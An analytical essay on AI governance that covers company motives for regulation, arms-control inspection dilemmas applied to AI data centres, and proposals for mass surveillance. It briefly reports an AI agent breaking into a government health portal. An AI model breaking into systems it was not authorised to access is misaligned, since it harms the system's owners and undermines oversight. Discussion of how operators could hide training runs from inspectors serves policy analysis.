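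The case shows that a government penalty may not make companies behave more safely, because a government can also punish a company for being too restrictive. If the penalty of 4 applied to a company that kept its limits while its rival dropped them, that company's payoff would fall from 2 to −2. A central overseer would have similar power over every company at once, so a company might resist it for fear that it would demand dangerous uses or forbid profitable ones.

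The quarrel did not end all cooperation. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before signing the accord.

### Why companies ask for rules

AI companies often ask for regulation, which is hard to explain if they simply oppose oversight. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to comply with Trump's voluntary order on reviewing new models (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). In September, company leaders asked for rules at the UN Security Council, and Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

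Company leaders may support regulation for at least three reasons. They may sincerely fear what they are building. They may want uniform rules, so that safety measures don't put them at a disadvantage and they don't have to satisfy a different regulator in every state. Or they may want rules that burden smaller rivals. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1 per cent of the income of a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent of the income of one that earns $50 million.

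| Explanation | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Accepting costly limits before rivals do; promptly reporting its own failures | Weakening promises once public attention fades |
| Wish for uniform rules | Backing strict and binding rules as long as rivals face them too | Opposing such rules even when they cover everyone |
| Protection from smaller rivals | Seeking licences or fixed costs that also apply to small developers | Supporting exemptions for small developers |

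Anthropic's arrangement with METR is some evidence of sincere concern, because the company gave up its veto over unfavourable findings before any law required it to. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had given up more. The change to its pause pledge suggests that it accepts burdensome limits more readily when rivals share them, which is consistent with wanting uniform rules. Its leaked prospectus for investors reportedly mentions existential risks, but this is weak evidence of its motives, since companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

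OpenAI's record gives more reason to doubt that safety is its main concern. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. It then left the case off a list of incidents it published. A company concerned mainly with safety would have reported the break-in sooner, whatever its rivals were doing, so fear of liability explains the delay better.

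The desire to hold back small competitors probably explains less about frontier models than critics suppose. In The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, says five technology companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. A small company that can't get enough chips can't compete at the frontier, with or without a licence. Rules could do more to hold back developers of cheaper open-weight models, so it matters who writes them. Since July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Altman told employees that the laboratories would have to create it without the government. Shared standards could make it easier for all three to accept safety measures, but they could also favour the three companies over anyone who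 had no part in writing them.

Companies' responses to a bill that made the accord law and sent the auditors' reports to a public authority would help distinguish these motives. A company that wanted uniform rules should support the bill, as long as it also covered foreign models sold in the United States. A company that supported the audits but fought to keep the reports within its own board would more likely be worried about liability and reputation. Its position on exempting small developers would show whether it also wanted protection from their competition.

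## Why inspection can threaten the security of the state inspected

A government that lets foreign inspectors into its AI data centres could lose more than a company that lets in outside evaluators. The company risks losing trade secrets to a competitor, but the inspectors may report to a country the government might one day have to fight. Even a government that intends to keep every promise in an agreement can therefore have a good reason to keep inspectors out.

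### Why states rarely agree to limit arms

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed this argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) to explain why rival states seldom agree to arm less. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that money through such agreements. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, nobody could arm in secret and neither side would need to trust the other.

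Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. Someone checking that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base and how good its permitted weapons are. For an agreement to work, inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. The transparency–security trade-off is severe when no level of inspection can do both.

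Suppose a state would gain 20 by secretly building a banned weapon and would lose 50 if caught. To remove the incentive to cheat, inspections must have at least a 40 per cent chance of detecting the weapon, since 40 per cent of 50 is 20. The agreement is worth 10 to the state, mostly in money it no longer spends on arms. If inspections that thorough expose secrets worth 15, the agreement would leave the state 5 worse off, and it will refuse even if it never intended to cheat. If they expose secrets worth only 6, the state comes out 4 ahead and can accept.

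Even without permission to inspect, rivals detect some cheating through satellites, spies and intercepted messages. If these methods alone catch a cheat 25 per cent of the time, three outcomes are possible.

| | Gain from cheating | Detection needed | Secrets exposed by inspectors | Net value of the agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor weapon | 10 | 20% | 0 (none needed) | 10 | Agreement without inspectors |
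| Major weapon, broad inspections | 20 | 40% | 15 | −5 | No agreement |
| Major weapon, narrow inspections | 20 | 40% | 6 | 4 | Agreement with inspectors |

This example treats exposure as a simple loss. In Coe and Vaynman's own model it does harm through a commitment problem. The inspecting state learns how to win a conflict more cheaply, and it cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned. The inspected state can deter itself from cheating, so to speak, only if

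δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here τ is the chance of detection in each period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in that period, G is what the state would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two sides save by having an agreement, which is the most a cheating state can lose, and δ is the weight the state puts on the next period. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating is revealed, either because inspectors find it or because the state has finished its weapon and displays it. This condition sets a minimum for τ. A second condition sets a maximum, because the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict improve as it sees more. The two sides can agree only if the maximum is at least as high as the minimum.

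In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the state was cheating, however decisive the weapon. On this account, the prospect that superintelligence would dominate every rival does not by itself rule out a treaty. However, the model assumes that the other side can offer the would-be builder enough to make restraint worthwhile. A government that expects its AI to give it permanent superiority might not find any offer big enough.

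### Battleships, missiles and objections to the theory

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily spies could count each kind of weapon. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and a French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a keel without the world knowing. The naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces did need them, because an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, but Britain refused to be inspected. The Admiralty admitted privately that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers worried that inspections would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard" to possible enemies and also to France, which was relying on a British promise to defend it against Germany.

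The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s are closer to the last two rows of the table. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American stealth technology and radar, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. For the second round they devised a sensor for the exit of one missile factory. It could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, concluding that their generals opposed them mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

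Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they study, including the one between the United States and Iraq after 1990, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They also judge the severity of the trade-off largely from officials' statements, and officials who want talks to fail have reason to call it severe.

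Sceptics of arms control have a simpler explanation for its rarity. In a 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they doubt that hostile states will limit weapons they need for their political goals. They add that Washington is usually reluctant to act when those states break an agreement, because it wants to protect the arms control process. In the worked example, if a state that gets caught has only an even chance of being punished, the chance of detection must be 80 per cent instead of 40, which requires more thorough inspections that will expose more secrets. Hostile aims are a real alternative explanation, because a government determined to have the weapon won't accept limits, whatever sensors are used. But hostility alone can't explain the pattern, since states have reached agreements in tense times as well as calm ones, according to an analysis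 in War on the Rocks.

States may also negotiate to gain an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer argues that governments seek disarmament, stability and advantage, often at once, and that the Nixon administration did so in the missile-defence treaty of 1972. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government seeking superiority should still want it at the lowest cost. Their argument is weaker if the government thinks it can win the race outright.

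Vaynman has since given more weight to domestic politics. In her 2026 book, she argues that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds of missile talks. The new leader and the new sensor therefore arrived at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Somebody also has to decide how much detection is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspectors. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise describe every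 imaginable way to cheat and keep raising the required rate of detection.

### What inspectors of AI would learn

Daley applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. An inspector might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what data passes between them and what program they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists model weights, algorithms, training data and user data among the industry's most sensitive information. A rival could also learn about the buildings and the armed forces that use them.

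Of the secrets an inspection could expose, a model's weights are the easiest to value. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector who copied the weights would therefore have the whole weapon, which isn't possible when inspecting missiles. A rival state that obtained the copy could use the model, remove its safeguards, and test it in private for inputs that make it fail. If the model helped to defend the owner's banks or army, the rival could use those inputs to attack them.

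**Training methods** help a rival build its next model. To confirm that a data centre ran the program it declared, a verifier could repeat part of the run and compare the results. This requires the code, which shows how the laboratory filters its data, orders its training and recovers when a run goes wrong. Preventing inspectors from copying the code wouldn't fully protect the laboratory, because they would remember what they read, and knowing that an unlikely method works can save a competitor months of experiments.

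The danger of revealing **data** depends on where the laboratory got it. Records of conversations with users could help a foreign intelligence service find people to blackmail. If an agency has trained a model on intercepted messages, the data would reveal whose messages the agency can read. Even a list of the public websites used for training would help a rival, who could plant misleading material on them before the next training run.

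The **layout of a data centre** would matter most to a saboteur. Some strategists expect rivals to attack the cooling systems or power supply of a project that threatens to dominate them, and an inspector would see both. Daley adds that inspections could show how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Like the Admiralty, a government might be hiding weakness. For example, it could have announced 100,000 chips while a third of them stood idle for lack of electricity.

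Military uses are hard to hide from inspectors who must account for every hour of computing, even if they agree not to look at the content. Suppose an army uses a tenth of a data centre to plan operations and process satellite images. If its share rises to a half over a weekend, a rival that sees the inspectors' records will learn that something is about to happen.

The rival can also combine reports that look harmless individually. Daley notes that a series of summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially if the rival compares them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. The rival can store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so a cautious government has to allow for inferences that nobody can make yet, and will release less. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access. Better analysis tools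 can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though they also make cheating easier to detect.

States could avoid some of this exposure by relying on their own intelligence. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes a rule from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which forbade each party to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of checking compliance. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, which is what the proposed treaty would restrict.

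Engineers are working on devices that would answer that question without revealing much else, but most are not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, remain hopeful about verification because physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. They may be right that inspections would detect violations, but sending in more people also exposes more of a state's secrets than any other method. An agreement reached soon would therefore have to accept the greatest exposure in exchange for verification.

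### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles or uranium

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish two ways this can obstruct an agreement. Inspectors may be unable to tell military use from civilian use, so they need to look more closely. The technology may also be used in so many industries and military units that a close inspection reveals much besides the weapon.

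Long-range missiles present neither problem today, but they were once hard to tell apart from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missile forces and its space programme. The United States wanted inspections to distinguish the two, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet military had moved its missiles into silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. Satellites could then tell them apart, so the two governments agreed to limit missiles without inspectors.

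The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not fear for their wider defences. They also saw a benefit, since inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

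Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI because the same chips can train a model to tutor children or to choose targets. It can also be hard to inspect separately, because both kinds of model may run in one building. Of the 24 military technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's study, five had both problems at some stage, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. States reached almost no agreements on these, and the one exception, the ban on biological weapons, has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to follow the same pattern.

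That forecast may be too gloomy for frontier training, which is only one part of AI. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is harder to hide than a drone workshop, and Daley places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker's more optimistic view that, with some preparation, the difficulties would fall to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. The paper agrees that nuclear inspection offers lessons but stresses that the comparison has important limits.

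| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Weight and enrichment of uranium, weight of plutonium | Number of chips, electricity, amount of computation |
| How the measurement relates to danger | Stable: about 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb | Changes whenever training methods improve |
| What else happens at the site | Mostly energy production and research | Commercial, scientific, intelligence and military work |
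| What a dishonest inspector could take | Designs and locations | A complete copy of the model |
| What a violation leaves behind | Particles that can last for years | Records that the operator can delete |

A limit on computation is particularly vulnerable to changing methods. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given model every year, after three years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring smaller data centres and more unrelated work under inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but that no comparable method can reliably detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Even if inspectors could verify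 the amount of computation, they could still miss a harmful system.

Even nuclear inspections can make a state worry about its security. Coe and Vaynman use this worry to explain why the 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had visited, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The attackers already knew where the main sites were, so the inspections may have made little difference. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centres will remember that sites open to inspectors were later bombed.

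### The Baruch Plan

Any government that dislikes a treaty can say that it needs to protect its secrets. Other governments can test the claim by offering inspections that would protect the secret it names. If the government still refuses, it probably has another reason. The trade-off between inspection and security concerns legitimate secrets that inspectors might see while looking for a banned weapon. A state that is hiding the weapon itself is cheating or preparing to cheat.

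The first attempt to put a dangerous technology under central control came within a year of Hiroshima. A group of American consultants was certain that inspections alone would fail as long as countries ran their own plants for making bomb material, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, including those on Soviet territory, while countries could do safer work under licence. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

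Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the system of control was working. It also tested two of them in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterward. The plan would have had foreigners survey Soviet uranium deposits and visit Soviet industry while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Without a veto, Moscow could also have expected America's friends to outvote it.

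These were serious reasons for a weak and secretive country to refuse inspections, but the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union would have refused them even with better safeguards. The American embassy in Moscow reported that the Soviet Union had no intention of giving up its "own gigantic atomic research project". A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The aide concluded that even a halt in American bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspections. The main secret was the bomb project itself, which any honest inspector would have had to report. Fear of exposure contributed to the refusal, but the Soviet wish for a bomb and the American head start explain more of it.

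The United States also had secrets to protect. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

When Baruch presented his plan in 1946, there was almost no civilian nuclear industry, so an international authority could have built the plants from the beginning. AI data centres already serve banks, hospitals and armies, so an authority today would have to take them from their owners. But no country has the monopoly on frontier AI that the United States had on the bomb, so the United States and China could open their facilities at the same time. A plan that let the leader keep its best models until everyone else had submitted would repeat the feature of Baruch's plan that Moscow found easiest to attack.

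### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no regular way to check that countries comply. In the 1990s, negotiators in Geneva began drafting a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text. He said it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The national security concern was largely about biodefence, meaning research on protection against germ weapons. According to Daley, the negotiators also quarrelled over export controls.

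Washington claimed that the protocol would expose secrets and still fall far short of the 40 per cent detection rate needed in the worked example. The claim about detection was plausible, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and its operator can clean it before inspectors arrive.

The United States had real biodefence secrets to protect from inspectors. In September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a small germ-production plant from commercially available parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn what an enemy might do. Inspectors could have revealed weaknesses in American defences, but they might also have asked whether such projects broke the Biological Weapons Convention, so secrecy protected the government from embarrassment as well as from attack.

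The argument about business secrets was weaker. American chemical companies had been receiving international inspectors since May 2000 under a different treaty, and the protocol borrowed some of that treaty's protections. The United States also did not propose a narrower protocol that would have met its objections, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. This suggests that its objections went beyond protecting the secrets it named.

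Safety research on AI could run into the same trouble as biodefence. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, testers have to draw that ability out of it, sometimes after removing its safeguards. A foreign inspector who saw only the records might reasonably suspect a weapons project. But AI sites are easier to find than biological ones, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, while a few people can grow germs in a few rooms.

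### Managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators had more success with chemical weapons. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of almost any site at short notice, but then, as with missiles, it began to worry about its own secrets. In the late 1980s British officials held practice inspections at their own military sites to see what a visiting team would learn. They found they could usually protect what was sensitive and still let the team do its work. The 1993 treaty included this approach, called managed access, in its rules.

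If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection. The other members can stop it only if three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to do so. The accused state has to admit the inspectors, but it may negotiate over what they see:

- It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers.
- It can have the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of visiting them all.
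- It can restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that the instruments reveal nothing about its other products.
- It can take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting it inside the agreed perimeter.

A state that hides something in this way must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is not a violation.

Chemical weapons have only a few military uses, but the chemicals needed to make them are common in industry, so much of the worry about inspections came from companies with trade secrets. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention once its rules protected those secrets, and nearly every country has joined it. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that objections based on secrecy can be sincere, because the objectors agreed to the treaty after negotiators addressed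 their concern.

Managed access did not remove every fear. American law still allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a confrontation. Routine inspections also missed things. In September 2017 the treaty's inspectorate confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

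*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that researchers see a strong analogy between the treaty's controls on ingredients and controls on AI chips. The analogy is weaker for inspections inside a facility. Chemicals leave residues that an inspector can find days later, but in 108 hours an operator could stop a forbidden training run, move the weights and delete the logs. Managed access to a data centre would therefore work only if trustworthy records had been accumulating before anyone reported a concern. Inspectors at a chemical plant can also test a pipe while the machine next to it is covered. In a data centre, permitted and forbidden programs may use the same chips an hour apart, so covering some of the equipment may not help.

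A country could let inspectors see more at less risk if it trained its large civilian models in data centres that its army and intelligence services never used. But it would have to pay for separate military data centres, and its rivals would then want to know what happened in them.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At the same time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA placed its own people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

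The inspectors had good reasons to visit the places Saddam most wanted to protect. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons and running his bodyguard. An inspector who learned how the office worked could use that knowledge to help disarm Iraq or to help kill Saddam. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security.

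Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, and outsiders learned how much they had missed only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, now largely to protect the regime. To outsiders this looked much like the earlier concealment, and senior American officials took it as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be worried about his own safety. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

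Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had not threatened its security, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive ones and there would have been no war. This may overstate the case, because Washington wanted Saddam gone for several reasons and might not have accepted any inspector's word that he was harmless. Other scholars argue that inspections could never have proved the absence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that a large American-led team settled the question after the invasion, at modest cost. But that team worked in an occupied country whose regime had already fallen, so its inspections could not endanger the regime.

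Inspection might still threaten a state's security even if a neutral third party did the inspecting and reported only whether the state had complied. In Iraq, the inspectors worked for a neutral body, the United Nations. A neutral inspectorate for AI would need experts who understand frontier training, and most of them work for companies or governments in the United States and China.

The comparison with Iraq exaggerates the danger in some ways. Few leaders depend on a data centre for their personal safety, although a government that uses AI to watch its opponents might see its servers much as Saddam saw the Special Security Office. Inspections also went only one way, since Iraq had no inspectors in the United States. If China and the United States inspected each other, each could respond to an abuse by expelling the other's inspectors or by spying in return.

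In another respect, a data centre is more exposed than a palace. Most of what a spy learned in Iraq went out of date as Saddam changed his guards and moved between houses. A spy who got close to the machines in a data centre might leave behind a small device or a few altered lines of software that could keep sending information after the inspectors left. The hosts would have to search thousands of servers to rule this out.

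## What a control system would have to know about ordinary users

Inspecting a data centre can expose a government's secrets, but whether an overseer would also have to learn about private people depends on what it wants to prevent. If it wants to prevent the training of a frontier model, it can look for buildings and machines, because training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison, or retrains a small model at home, uses the same equipment as everybody else, so the overseer has to monitor what people do on their computers to find that person.

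| What the overseer wants to prevent | What it would watch | Who would come under observation |
|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | Chip sales, electricity use, large data centres | A few companies and governments |
| Small-scale training or retraining | Rented computing power, privately owned chips | Universities, small firms, hobbyists |
| Misuse of a model that a company runs | Conversations with the model | Everyone who uses the service |
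| Misuse of a downloaded model | Personal computers and their owners | Potentially everyone |

A treaty on large training runs needs only the first row. Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its worldwide surveillance, would cover the whole table.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The best-known argument for near-total monitoring is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which covers dangerous technology in general and uses AI as only one example. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

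According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

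The case for monitoring everyone then has six premises:

1. Continued invention may produce a weapon that one person or a small group can make from common materials.
2. A few people would use it even at the cost of their own lives, so threats of punishment would not stop them.
3. Nobody can keep the knowledge secret for long or take the materials out of circulation.
4. States would therefore have to stop every attempt while it was being prepared, which means watching everybody.
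5. One state that refused to do this would endanger all the others, so some institution must be able to compel it.
6. The system would take years to build, but the warning might last only days, so the system must exist beforehand.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to commit such an attack. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people.

Bostrom illustrates the necessary monitoring with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, which he calls a "freedom tag" because the name sounds Orwellian. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

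He doesn't conclude that anyone should build it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument gives a reason for surveillance, but other reasons may outweigh it, and its strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

The argument also applies to only some AI dangers. It depends on a weapon that people can make from common materials, but the chips for frontier training are scarce. If the danger comes from a race between a few powerful states, Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance could easily make things worse. Modern states fought their bloodiest wars with the help of tight control over their own people. His reasoning therefore supports watching individuals only if a person with ordinary equipment can do enormous damage with AI.

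Some critics doubt that individuals are becoming more dangerous. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, says that nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. It quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared the deadliness of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the danger is already rising, but it is weaker against Bostrom, because a single discovery could break a pattern that had held for centuries.

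Others accept that a black ball may exist but doubt that governments would use surveillance to stop it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that economists have long known farm subsidies to be wasteful, yet nearly every country pays them because a small, politically active group benefits. A state that could see everything might likewise neglect a pandemic, or even start one to stay in power. The essay adds that cheap vaccines and protective equipment could defend people without any surveillance. A commenter replies that Bostrom defines a black ball as something such defences cannot stop. That definition keeps his argument consistent but makes it harder to know whether any real technology is a black ball.

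### Turchin's predictive police

Turchin's AI police would look mainly for unauthorised AI research, but also for biological and nuclear threats. It would identify every researcher and company able to do dangerous work and search for early signs of trouble. As an example, he cites predictive policing in New Orleans, where police used Palantir software to analyse people's social networks, pick out potential criminals and watch them more closely. He thinks the AI police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots.

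A control system without blind spots would have to monitor people, not just laboratories. A researcher can leave an institute and carry on at home with rented computers, so the police would have to follow the researcher. The early signs that somebody is building a superintelligence would also be hard to interpret, because students and start-ups buy chips, read papers on training methods and hire engineers every day. Software can learn to predict burglaries from thousands of past cases, but it couldn't learn to recognize these signs in the same way because nobody has built a superintelligence before.

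Turchin says the system could support a worldwide totalitarian government, or corrupt officials could use it to enrich themselves, as in what he calls a mafia state. It could also have a blind spot at its centre, which he says often happens in overcentralised systems. For example, the AI police might inspect every laboratory except the one that maintains the AI police, whose staff would have the best data and nobody watching them. Turchin suggests making everyone transparent to everyone else, or spreading the work over a network of watchers, but does not explain how either would work.

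Bostrom also worries about abuse. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs, and if a bad government took over the whole world, no other country would be left to show a better way. Even an unused system would be a risk because a later government could switch it on, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need, with names and faces removed. He admits that he doesn't know how likely this is to work.

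Bostrom's safeguards also have a commitment problem. Today's governments can promise restraint, but their successors would inherit the equipment and could replace the independent parties. Citizens who object can organise against an ordinary government, but one with the panopticon could see them doing so from the first conversation. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This is possible, but only if the system stays careful for as long as it exists.

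Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see a danger in the aim of protecting "humanity" itself. Someone has to decide who speaks for humanity, and they expect this to be a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which is a condition that might lead to harm. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but powers against a risk have no obvious end, since somebody could always build dangerous AI.

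Surveillance might create some of the attackers it is meant to find. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarian rule drives some people to want catastrophe. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence. Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, and by similar reasoning doubling the number would not add much. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can steer research away from the dangerous ones.

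### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

Even an honest overseer would accuse many innocent people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 1,000 of them are planning an attack, and that a program scanning all users' conversations catches 99 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. Suppose also that a review of the flagged users keeps the flag on 95 per cent of the real offenders and clears 99 per cent of the innocent.

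| | Offenders | Innocent people | Innocent people per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 1.2 billion | about 1.2 million |
| Flagged by the program | 990 | about 1.2 million | about 1,200 |
| Still suspected after one review | about 940 | about 12,000 | about 13 |
| Still suspected after two reviews | about 890 | about 120 | about 0.13 |

The program correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent users, but offenders are so rare that a person it flags has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being one. For half of the people it flags to be offenders, it could wrongly flag only one innocent user in 1.2 million.

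One review improves the odds to about 1 in 14, but it requires reviewers to read the private conversations of 1.2 million people. At ten minutes each, this would take 200,000 hours. A weekly scan would need 5,000 full-time reviewers. If it wrongly flagged different people each week, about 61 million users would come under suspicion in a year.

Each review also lets more offenders escape. About 60 of the 1,000 have escaped after one review, and about 110 after two. That would be an excellent result for ordinary crime, but if each offender could destroy a city it would be a disaster, and the overseer would be tempted to skip the reviews and act on the first alarm.

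These numbers assume that the reviews make mistakes independently. But a novelist researching a poisoning may look guilty to the software and to a human reviewer for the same reason. If the first review cleared only 90 per cent of innocent people, 120,000 would remain under suspicion instead of 12,000. Offenders would also adapt, for instance by spreading their questions over several accounts, so the program would probably catch fewer than 99 per cent of them.

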